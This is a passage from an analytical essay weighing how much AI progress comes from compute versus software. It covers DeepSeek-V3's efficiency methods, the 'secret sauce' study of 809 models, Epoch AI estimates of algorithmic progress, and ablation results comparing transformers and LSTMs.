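LeCun's alternative is a world model, which predicts how an action will change the world. A robot with a good world model could predict the results of several ways of lifting a glass and choose one that wouldn't spill the water. Such a system would learn from video, audio and scientific data as well as text. Smith (2025) adds that LeCun's company, AMI Labs, wants its systems to understand physics and have persistent memory. AMI Labs has raised more than $1 billion, and LeCun, like Sutskever, has a company whose value depends on his being right.

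At a 2026 conference, Yann LeCun accepted that language models can pass the bar exam and write code, but called them essentially useless for "real signals" such as video or data from industrial sensors (French Tech Journal, *LeCun at RAISE*, 2026). He thinks this is why there are still no domestic robots and no cars that can drive themselves anywhere without a person.

These limits concern the physical world, so gains in programming do not count against them. But the limits are weaker evidence against language models than they seem. Developers of self-driving cars have relied heavily on other kinds of network, so the lack of a car that can drive anywhere suggests that AI in general still struggles with the physical world, and does not show that language models are the cause.

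Sutskever's predictions are about the same systems that have improved so quickly. He said that the current approach would "go some distance and then peter out", and there is no sign of that yet. Zvi describes capabilities as advancing "scary fast" in *AI #195*, a weekly AI news review covering the release of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. In *AI #193*, he quotes Anthropic's filing for its share sale, in which the company warns that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Companies list many risks in such filings, so this is weaker evidence than a measurement.

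One of Sutskever's examples was a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. Zvi reports that Cisco now plans to have two people rewrite 98% of its old code within two years, with AI doing much of the work. This is only a plan, but it would make little sense if models still often got stuck in such loops.

None of this refutes Sutskever, who expected models to keep improving for a while and predicted that a system that learns like a person was 5 to 20 years away. His central claim is also hard to test. Forethought knows of no clear public method for measuring how well a model generalises beyond the kinds of tasks it trained on. Models may have improved because they generalise better, or because developers trained them on many more kinds of task.

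### DeepSeek-V3 as a test case

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, when American export controls limited its access to the best chips. The model is therefore a useful test of how much ideas can make up for limited hardware. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes what the company changed.

The most important change was probably the mixture of experts, which DeepSeek had developed in earlier models. An ordinary transformer uses nearly all its parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V3 divides most of its parameters among small sub-networks called experts, and a router chooses 8 of 256 for each token. As a result, the model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time.

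The router has to spread the work, because if it favours a few experts, the chips holding the others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model perform worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus. If $s_i$ measures how well expert $i$ suits a token and $b_i$ is its bonus, the router picks the eight experts with the highest

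$$s_i + b_i$$

After each training step, the bonus goes down slightly for overloaded experts and up slightly for underloaded ones. The bonus affects only which experts the router picks. How much each chosen expert contributes to the output still depends on $s_i$ alone. DeepSeek also kept a penalty, but made it extremely small.

Another change reduced the memory needed to run the model. As a transformer generates text, it stores numbers about every earlier token to use in predicting the next one, and this cache can fill a chip's memory when the text is long. DeepSeek compressed the entry for each token into a much shorter list of numbers. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that this shrank the cache by up to 93.3%.

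DeepSeek also trained the model to predict more than one token ahead and did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which use less memory than the usual 16-bit ones. It arranged the work so that chips kept calculating while data travelled between them.

The result used about an eleventh as many chip-hours as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, according to a comparison by Henry Josephson for Epoch AI.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
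|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 405 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Chip-hours for the final model | 2.788 million (H800) | 30.84 million (H100) |

The H100 is also the more powerful chip. Yet DeepSeek's model, in the company's own tests, beat every other open model on broad knowledge benchmarks and was comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its mixture-of-experts design could explain most of the saving. Llama uses 11 times as many parameters per token as DeepSeek's model, so by the 6ND rule it needs 11 times the compute to train on the same amount of text.

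DeepSeek estimated that training the model cost $5.576 million, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. The estimate excludes earlier research and ablations, so it covers the cost of using the ideas but not of finding them. DeepSeek also distilled some of the model's reasoning ability from its R1 series of reasoning models, and the estimate excludes the cost of training those.

Josephson says that the most effective of these changes work best at scale. The advantage of a mixture of experts seems to grow with training compute, according to two studies cited by Forethought. Compressing the cache does little for a small model that handles short texts and has memory to spare. Calculating while data is in transit helps only when a model is spread over many chips. DeepSeek groups 32 chips into a unit even to process users' prompts, and divides the experts among them. It had less compute than its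 American rivals, but it trained on 2,048 chips, far more than most university researchers could use.

However, researchers can sometimes discover an idea that helps at scale without running a large experiment. They can calculate on paper how much memory compressing the cache would save in a large model, then use small models to check whether the compression hurts quality. Larger runs are still useful for finding problems that did not appear in the small ones.

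### Can ideas overcome a shortage of compute?

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can compete with them. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A developer with less compute can invent better methods, copy those of its rivals or train on the outputs of their models. Copying and training on outputs mainly help it catch up, so it needs to invent better methods to get ahead.

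A shortage of compute encourages invention. DeepSeek had strong reasons to look for savings, and a risky idea that fails costs less in a smaller training run. But richer companies can test more ideas and hire more of the best researchers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. Google invented the transformer, and OpenAI developed the first reasoning model.

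AlexNet is perhaps the best example of a small group overtaking the field through ideas. Three researchers at the University of Toronto beat established computer-vision groups using two graphics chips. But hardly anyone else was training large networks on such chips at the time, so they had no rival with similar methods and much more compute. OpenAI's lead over Google in language models around 2020 is a less clear case. Google was much richer and had invented the transformer, but OpenAI pulled ahead by putting more compute into a single language model.

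More recent successes look like catching up. After OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in 2024, several developers released their own within months, some using much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, compared with a speculative guess of 4 × 10^25 for o1. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months. Sutskever observes that when a rival succeeds, others learn that something is possible even if they don't learn how to do it, which makes them more willing to invest in finding a way.

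Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, also helps developers catch up faster. Epoch AI says that about 4 billion tokens of output are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling Claude. The method works less well for much smaller models. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed across a broad range of abilities severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

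Epoch AI concludes that compute is the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier, though it admits that its evidence is limited and does not rule out an upset from a big breakthrough. Ideas could still be very important to the field as a whole. They often spread between companies within months, while chips don't, so at any given time the companies differ more in their compute than in their ideas. For example, comparing companies cannot show how much the transformer contributed if they all use it.

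### Would someone else have found the idea?

If other groups would have found an idea anyway, its discoverer only made it available earlier. How much earlier depends on how many others were looking. Suppose each group has a constant chance of success and would take ten years on average alone. If ten groups are looking and one succeeds, the first of the other nine would have succeeded 10/9 years later on average, or about 13 months. If only one other group was looking, the average wait would have been ten years.

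Many groups rushed to build reasoning models after seeing o1, so their speed is better evidence of how easy the idea was to copy than of how soon they would have found it themselves. If Sutskever is right that companies crowded into the same approach, then many groups could probably have found improvements to that approach, but few could have found ideas outside it.

The objection reduces the credit due to the discoverer, but the field still cannot use an idea until somebody finds it. The objection supports the case for compute only if growing compute makes the discovery likely. Forethought argues that it often does, because many ideas give a larger advantage at larger scale. If a researcher built a new architecture so badly that it lost nine-tenths of its advantage, it would look worse than the old one in a small experiment where the advantage should have been sixfold. In a large experiment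 where the advantage should have been a thousandfold, it would still be a hundred times as efficient. Forethought therefore claims that even a badly built transformer would stand out by 2026. This reasoning implies that finding such ideas takes less research taste as compute grows.

However, this argument assumes that the computers of 2026 would have existed anyway. Companies bought so many chips partly because transformers kept improving as they grew. Without an architecture that improved so reliably, investors would have had less reason to pay for the chips, and the large experiments that made the transformer's advantage obvious might have come much later.

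Some ideas also received little notice for years. Multi-query attention, which shrinks the key-value cache, dates from 2019. Josephson writes that researchers first tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, and that it became crucial as models grew. Compute made the idea more valuable, but anyone thinking about large models in 2019 could have calculated how much memory it would save.

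Reasoning models are a stronger example of compute being available before the idea that used it. Epoch AI estimates that R1 used about a fifth of the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released 18 months before o1. R1 benefited from DeepSeek's efficiency gains, and with the methods of early 2023 it would have needed more compute, perhaps as much as GPT-4 or somewhat more. Even so, at least one company seems to have had roughly enough compute for a reasoning model well before anyone released one. The delay was probably due more to the search for a method that worked than to a lack of compute for training, although the experiments needed to find that method may have taken some of the time.

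## How much of measured progress is compute and how much is software

Individual cases such as the transformer and reasoning models cannot show how much ideas have contributed overall, because each side can choose cases that support its view. Researchers have therefore tried to measure software progress, which is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, and to compare it with the growth of training compute. Many call this algorithmic progress, but their measurements also include gains from better data.

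Researchers estimate the rate of software progress in two ways. One is to choose a fixed score and track the least compute anyone needs to reach it. This requires few assumptions but uses only the handful of models that set records. The other is to fit a scaling law with an extra term for time, which separates the effect of more compute from the effect of a model being newer. This uses many more models, but can give the wrong rate if the law has the wrong form.

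### Tracking a fixed score

Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute image-recognition networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, whose five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of images. They trained newer networks from public code until each reached that accuracy. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 1/44 of the compute that AlexNet needed in 2012, which means the requirement halved about every 16 months. By comparison, Moore's law would have made hardware 11 times as efficient over those seven years.

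The newer networks saved compute in different ways. GoogLeNet needed 1/11 as many passes through the training images as AlexNet, but each pass took about 2.6 times the compute, so it used 4.3 times less compute overall. EfficientNet needed 1/22 as many passes, and each took half as much compute as AlexNet's. Part of the gain came from choosing a suitable size. When Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50, a network built for higher accuracy, it reached AlexNet's accuracy with about half the compute.

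The measured 44-fold gain depends on minor choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Adjusting the newer networks' learning rate more smoothly during training often made them look two to four times as efficient, with little effect on their final accuracy. But Hernandez and Brown did little to tune the newer networks to reach AlexNet's accuracy quickly, so 44 could be too low. When they used ResNet-50's higher accuracy as the target, they found that the compute needed halved every 17 months, nearly the same rate.

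The method can give absurd estimates over short periods. Epoch AI's example is GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed for the same performance fell fivefold every month, it would fall about 240 million-fold in a year. The two developers probably differed in efficiency all along, and their release dates happened to be close together.

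### Adding time to a scaling law

Ho and colleagues used the other method on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They took each model's loss on standard collections of text, mainly Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, and added time to the scaling law introduced earlier:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{(N e^{g_N t})^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D e^{g_D t})^{\beta}}$$

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. Software makes each parameter go further at a rate g_N and each token of training data go further at a rate g_D. Because training compute is about 6ND, the two rates add up to the growth of effective compute from software alone. The compute needed for a given loss therefore halves every

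$$\frac{\ln 2}{g_N + g_D}$$

years. Ho and colleagues estimated a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of about 2.7 times a year. The published version gives a wider interval of about 2 to 22 months, equivalent to anything from 1.5 to 64 times a year.

Extended from 2014 to 2023, the central rate gives a software gain of about 22,000-fold. Training compute grew roughly a million-fold in the same period, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. Ho and colleagues attribute slightly under two-thirds of this growth to physical compute, and the log method used earlier gives about 58%.

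*Algorithmic progress in language models* used Shapley values to divide the improvement in prediction from one model to a later one between compute and algorithms. Compute accounted for 60–95% and algorithms for 5–40%, depending on the pair of models. Larger models and more data accounted for about 59% of the improvement between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 LSTM, and about 93% between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3. This share more likely rose because developers began to increase compute much faster than because software progress slowed, since software did not clearly slow down after the transformer appeared. In image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* found compute and algorithms roughly equal in importance.

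The 22,000-fold gain is an extrapolation. No model in the data matched an older one using as little as a ten-thousandth of its compute. Ho and colleagues note that early researchers probably never trained models large enough for such a comparison, but the figure remains untested. They also warn against concluding that today's methods would let a tiny model match a very large one, since some innovations may help only at large scale. Their formula also cannot separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data, because either would make the same D more effective.

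### Combining many benchmarks

Recent models are better known for their scores on tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge than for their loss on Wikipedia. But each test is useful only for a while, because early models all fail it and later ones all pass. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that model m's score on benchmark b follows

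$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that took both.

To estimate software progress, they related capability to training compute F:

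$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b_m$$

The slope k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the software. The slope was estimated within three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in one family share the same algorithms and data. The average was 0.168. The calculated value of b for the most capable models at each date rose by 0.297 a year. A year of software progress therefore raised capability as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

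The estimate of software progress depends heavily on k, which was fitted to families of only four models each. The less that added compute raises capability, the more of the improvement software has to explain. The Llama 2 family gives a software gain of 4 times a year, and Llama 3.1 gives 20. Across the families, the plausible range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. Fitting k to all the models at once gives 2.7 times a year, but that method is biased towards crediting compute, since newer models tend to have both more compute and better software. As a check, the same researchers tracked the least compute needed to reach each of ten bands of capability. The yearly gains ranged from 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10.

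In 2026, Anson Ho, the lead author of both studies, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI. His best guess is that software makes training about 10 times as efficient each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. His guess covers both pre-training and post-training, though he says none of the estimates fully captures post-training because developers publish so little about the compute they use for it. The table compares his guess with the estimates he drew on, including Aaron Scher's from 2025, and with the older figure for image recognition.

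| Estimate | Coverage | Approach | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition | Fixed score | 1.7 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training | Scaling law with time | 3 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | Statistical model | 3 (2–40) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | Many benchmarks | 6 (1–50) |
| Scher, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | Fixed score | 16 (median) |
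| Anson Ho, 2026 | All training | Judgement | 10 (2–50) |

Ho calls the evidence shoddy, but he thinks it unlikely that several methods would all show fast progress by coincidence. He also notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used the same training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This implies a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

Ho's best guess is that software efficiency grows tenfold each year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's software would be about a million times as efficient as that of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, even though both models are transformers. Ho suspects that better data explains much of this gain, along with a few innovations whose benefits grow with scale, as in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, but he is not sure that the two together are enough to explain it.

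### When compute and software go together

The scaling law with a time term assumes that all developers at a given date have equally good software. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that this is plainly false and could bias the results. If the developers with the most money have both the most compute and the best software, a regression attributes all of their models' advantage to compute. It then overstates the effect of compute and understates software progress.

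Whitfill works this out for a simplified case in which loss depends only on data:

$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta \ln D - \beta g t - \beta \varepsilon$$

Here g is the rate of software progress, and ε is how much better a developer's software is than the average at that date. The researcher leaves ε out because she cannot observe it. If ε tends to be high when D is high, she will overestimate β and underestimate g.

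The correlation between software quality and data could also be negative. A developer with much better software might win with a modest amount of data and have no reason to use more, while its rivals use huge amounts to keep up. The regression would then overstate software progress. Whitfill says it is hard to know which effect is stronger. He simulated data with a true software gain of 45% a year, using the dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' models. The regression estimates were 16.5% a year with a correlation of 0.5 and 93% with a correlation of −0.5. The size of the error depends on how much developers are assumed to differ.

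Whitfill also offers tentative evidence that the bias is negative. Experiments that hold algorithms fixed give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. If selection explained the whole difference, software progress could be about a ninth as fast as they estimated, and a threefold yearly gain would shrink to about 13%.

This part of the argument is weaker than it looks, because Ho and colleagues left the floor E out of their main fit. Suppose the true loss L is E + R, where R is the part that better training can remove. Leaving out the floor shrinks the data exponent from β to about βR/L and the effect of time from βg to about βgR/L, so their ratio, the rate of progress, is still g. The fit can therefore produce a very low exponent without distorting the rate of progress. Ho and colleagues also report that including a floor makes little difference to their halving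 times. The general objection still stands, because their data don't show how software quality and compute were related across developers.

Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated k within families of models, which avoids much of the problem but leaves few models to work with. Whitfill recommends experiments, in which researchers choose the compute and the algorithms themselves. He also suggests looking for events that changed developers' compute but not their software.

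### The "secret sauce" study

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, allow for differences between developers directly. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They then fitted

$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

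- The left side is the log-odds of model i's score y, after a correction for lucky guesses. Log-odds allow for the fact that scores cannot pass 100%.
- β₀ is a constant, which sets the starting point.
- β_c log c is the effect of training compute, with c counted as 6 × parameters × tokens.
- δ is shared progress, the average advantage of all models released in the same period. The study divides its two and a half years into three periods.
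- ν is the advantage of a particular developer, the "secret sauce" of the title. Ten major developers have their own terms, and the others fall into three groups by the typical size of their models.
- ε is whatever remains, such as an unusually good or bad training run, or tuning for particular tasks.

The estimate of β_c is 0.789, so ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Dividing any other effect by β_c gives the equivalent number of tenfold increases in compute. Shared progress between the first and last periods is 0.692, which is equivalent to 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5, times the compute. A developer in early 2023 would have needed about 7.5 times the compute of a typical late-2024 model to match its performance. Almost all of this gain appeared between the first and second periods, and none appeared between the second and third. Shared progress may have stalled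 then, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate gain.

Efficiency varies more between developers than between periods. By this measure, Microsoft uses compute about 60 times as efficiently as the small developers, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficiently. The estimated advantages of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are so imprecise that they could be zero. Efficiency also varies widely between models from the same developer. Among the major developers, after allowing for release date, a model at the 90th percentile uses compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. On a test of difficult mathematics, the ratio is 186.

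Mertens and colleagues used Shapley values to divide the variation in scores among its sources. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% and model-specific factors explain 47%. The remaining 21% is mostly differences between developers, and a small part is shared progress. These shares describe why models differ, and most of the 809 were well behind the leaders.

The frontier comparison is between the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The corrected score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, and training compute grew about 5,000-fold. A second comparison, of the smallest models from major developers that scored at least 15%, goes from Google's Flan UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. The table shows how much each term added to the log-odds in each comparison.

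| Source of change | Best model | Smallest model scoring 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (from unrounded figures) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute alone accounts for more than all of the improvement, because GPT-4.5 was inefficient for its size. The compute used to reach a fixed score fell 50-fold, and better software compensated for the reduction. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, compute at that score fell about 8,000-fold.

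### How firm is the frontier result?

The study's main claim is that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. It puts compute's share at 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. These are shares of each model's whole score, so they depend on the baseline from which the score is measured. The published coefficients reproduce both figures if the baseline is a model trained with about 10^18 FLOP, which is a tiny amount. A baseline of 10^21 FLOP would lower the shares to about 62% and 84%.

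The 5,000-fold growth in compute is also unusually large for under two years. In the data, Llama 2 70B is the best model of the first period, although OpenAI had released GPT-4 a few months earlier. Using Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute, growth from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 would be about 190-fold. The figure for GPT-4.5 is uncertain because OpenAI has not published the model's size, and Mertens and colleagues relied on an estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai.

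Calculating compute as 6 × parameters × tokens also overstates it for mixture-of-experts models if all parameters are counted, because these models use only a small part of them for each token. The study lists DeepSeek-V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, which is what the formula gives for all of its parameters and its 14.8 trillion training tokens. The true figure is about 18 times smaller. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 is too high for the same reason, the model's apparent inefficiency could be mostly a counting error.

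This affects the study's main check, in which Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect estimates, making DeepSeek-V3 the best model of the last period. In that check, compute added 1.5 to the log-odds, out of a total rise of about 1.8 implied by the scores. The study's table gives the total as 2.5, but the four parts it lists add up to 1.2. With the smaller compute figure for DeepSeek-V3, compute's contribution would fall to about 0.5, and software would account for most of the rise. A full correction would require recounting the compute for every mixture-of-experts model and fitting the equation again, which could change the coefficients.

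Compute may also have a smaller effect for large models. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the equation only to the 61 larger models from major developers, the estimated effect of a tenfold increase in compute fell from 0.789 to 0.467. Shared progress is then equivalent to about 50 times the compute instead of 7.5. This estimate is very uncertain, and errors in the compute figures would tend to lower the estimated effect of compute. But the larger models are closer to the frontier, so the result is a reason to doubt that the full sample gives the right weights at the frontier.

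The sample also contains far fewer separate training runs than models, because outside developers often adapt an existing model and publish the result. On the leaderboard that supplied most of the data, 770 models shared the training-token counts of 211 base models. The large differences between individual models therefore partly reflect how people adapted the same base model.

### Why both claims can be true

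Software has improved quickly, even though compute accounts for most of the frontier's progress. Software's share is small because compute has grown much faster. In the secret sauce study, shared software improved about 7.5-fold in some 20 months, or roughly 3.5 times a year, which is fast by the standards of most technologies. Compared with a 5,000-fold rise in compute, that improvement makes up only about a fifth of the progress by the log method.

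The two claims also concern different models. A company can use better software to match last year's best model for less money, but to beat that model it uses both better software and more compute. Software progress can therefore make existing abilities cheap very quickly while the best new models remain extremely expensive to train.

This only partly reconciles the estimates. Under the log method, compute gets most of the credit only if it grows faster than software improves. In the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, training compute doubles every six months, or grows fourfold a year. At that rate, the shares would be as follows.

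| Software gain per year | Share due to compute |
|---|---|
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 56% |
| 10 | 38% |
| 50 | 26% |

If Anson Ho's best guess of tenfold a year is right, software has contributed more than compute at that rate of compute growth, but his range is wide enough that the opposite could be true. The older estimates of about threefold a year imply that compute has contributed slightly more, but they largely leave out gains from post-training.

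### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Mertens and colleagues' data end in March 2025, when developers were turning to reinforcement learning. The study excludes ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because the data did not capture the compute they use while reasoning. When those models were included, progress at the frontier depended less on compute, though compute remained the largest factor. Counting training tokens is also a poor way to measure the compute used in reinforcement learning, because generating many attempts at each problem takes compute too.

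GPT-5 broke the pattern of OpenAI's earlier leading models because it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI does not publish these figures, but a September 2025 article in Epoch AI's collection *AI software progress* discusses the likely reasons for the drop. On the scale built by Ho, Denain and colleagues, GPT-5 at its highest setting scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. That gap is about as large as a year of normal progress at the frontier, though the models came out about half a year apart. If training compute did not rise, software must account for the whole gap, which at the average value of k is equivalent to about 28 times the training compute.

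GPT-5 is a serious counterexample to the view that the frontier advances only with larger training runs. Anson Ho likewise says that capabilities improved in the year before his 2026 review without much growth in training compute. But OpenAI may still have needed the larger GPT-4.5 run to build GPT-5. Ho thinks there is some chance that o3, a reasoning model released between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, was partly distilled from GPT-4.5, and GPT-5 may have benefited in a similar way. GPT-5 also thinks at length before it answers, so some of its advantage comes from compute used after training. The same Epoch AI article predicted that GPT-6 would probably not repeat the reduction in training compute.

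## Whether software gains come from a few large ideas or many small ones

Estimates of software progress are usually yearly rates, such as threefold or tenfold, which make progress look steady whether it comes from many small ideas or a few large ones. Hundreds of researchers might each slightly reduce the compute needed for training, and these savings would compound. The same average rate could also come from a long-tailed distribution of gains, in which most ideas contribute very little and a few contribute most of the total.

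Past progress is a better guide to future progress if it came from many small ideas than if it came from a few large ones. Suppose software became 1,000 times as efficient over ten years. If this took 38 improvements of 1.2 times each, losing any one of them would have made little difference, and a forecaster could reasonably expect similar progress to continue. If instead one idea contributed a factor of 250 and all the others together a factor of 4, progress over the next ten years would depend mostly on whether somebody found another idea that large.

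### Amodei's multipliers

In a January 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that every frontier AI company regularly finds "compute multipliers", his term for ideas that reduce the cost of a given result. With a multiplier of 2, a developer can train a model that scores 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. According to Amodei, most multipliers are small, at about 1.2, but companies sometimes find a medium one of about 2 and occasionally a very large one of about 10. He wrote that companies then spend the savings on training better models.

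*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes a longer passage of the essay, in which Amodei guesses that the gains come to about fourfold a year. Amodei's distribution has a long tail, but he does not say how often gains of each size occur, so his account is consistent with progress coming mainly from a few large ideas or from many small ones. One tenfold gain equals nearly 13 of the small ones multiplied together. Four small gains and one medium one each year would multiply to 4.1, so a company could reach his guessed rate without ever finding a large one, and the small ones would supply about half of the gain on a log scale. A tenfold idea every three years would add another factor of about 2.2 a year and would then be the largest single contributor.

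### What the ablations found

Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the ideas behind the software gains of 2012 to 2023. They first ran ablations on a very small modern transformer, replacing one component at a time with an older or simpler version. The table shows how much less compute the model needed to reach the same loss with each modern component than with its replacement.

| Modern choice | Older or simpler choice | Gain |
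|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer's main computation | Normalising after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler kind of normalisation | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Best learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | under 1.05 |

Normalisation rescales the numbers inside a network so that they stay in a workable range. An activation function is a non-linear rule that lets a network represent more than straight-line relationships. A learning-rate schedule sets the size of the weight adjustments at each stage of training. None of these choices doubled efficiency, and a few accounted for most of the benefit.

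The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of recurrent network that transformers replaced, but multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7 times. The step from the LSTM to an early-style transformer accounts for a factor of about six in both figures. Almost all of the discrepancy therefore comes from the four later components described earlier, which together gave a gain of 1.33 times instead of 3.55.

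A company that keeps a list of multipliers could make the same mistake if several teams test their changes against the same old recipe and someone multiplies the results, which would make the total too high. Multiplying the gains is valid, at least at the scale of the test, if researchers add each change to the latest recipe and measure the extra gain. Amodei does not explain which procedure produced his figures.

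Some improvements were hard to test in such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took rough values for them from other studies. They used a factor of 2 for mixture of experts, up to 3 for better datasets and about 1.6 for better tokenisers, which split text into tokens. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives a total of about 76. Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain for the same period, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained. One possible explanation was that some ideas help much more in large models than in the tiny ones used for the ablations.

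### The LSTM and the transformer at different scales

To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They used the same collection of web text for every model and tuned the learning rates separately for each architecture. They then subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from the loss and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute. The final experiments took three days on eight chips.

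As compute increased, the modern transformer's loss above the floor fell faster than the LSTM's, with an exponent of 0.093 against 0.067. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to bring its loss to within 3.4 of the floor, and 29 times as much to bring it to within 2.5. Based on the fitted lines, it would need about 77 times as much at the compute levels of 2017.

An early-style transformer, with the four later components reverted, had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one. The later components therefore reduced the compute needed by roughly the same factor at every scale. Even if the small difference in exponents is real, it would only double that factor as compute rose ten-million-fold. Replacing the optimiser with stochastic gradient descent did not noticeably change the exponent either, although it made training less stable.

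### How one old idea can look like continuing progress

Two power laws show why a difference in slope matters so much. Suppose the loss above the floor is $aC^{-p}$ with an older method and $bC^{-q}$ with a newer one, where C is training compute and q is larger than p. To match a new-method model trained with compute C, a developer using the older method needs an amount $C_{\text{old}}$ that satisfies

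$$a\,C_{\text{old}}^{-p} = b\,C^{-q}$$

Solving for $C_{\text{old}}$ and dividing by C gives the newer method's compute-equivalent gain:

$$G(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/p} C^{\,q/p-1}$$

If the slopes are equal, the exponent on C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. With the measured slopes of 0.067 and 0.093, the exponent is about 0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. The training compute of notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year, so the advantage over the LSTM would have grown by a factor of about 1.7 a year even if nobody had improved the transformer after 2017.

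The measured rate of progress also depends on which older method serves as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The series becomes 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but shows no yearly gain relative to ordinary transformers if mixture of experts is worth a constant factor of 2. Both measurements are correct, but the second is the relevant one for a developer who already uses transformers. That developer's scaling law already includes the benefit of the transformer's steeper slope, so adding 63% a year for software would count that benefit twice.

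Byrnes argues that this effect largely explains the 8-month halving time found by Ho and colleagues. Their formula gives all models the same scaling exponents. If transformers improve faster with scale than other models, large transformers do better than the formula predicts from their size and data. Because large models also tend to be recent, the fit can then attribute the difference to the passage of time.

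A commenter on Byrnes's essay objected that the sample contains many models from after 2018, at different dates and scales. If later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, the fit should have shown no progress in those years. This is right in principle, but compute and release date rose together in the data, as the commenter also noted. Few models from different dates can therefore be compared at the same compute, and the estimate is very noisy. The effect Byrnes describes is probably present, but its size is unclear.

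### Chinchilla rebalancing

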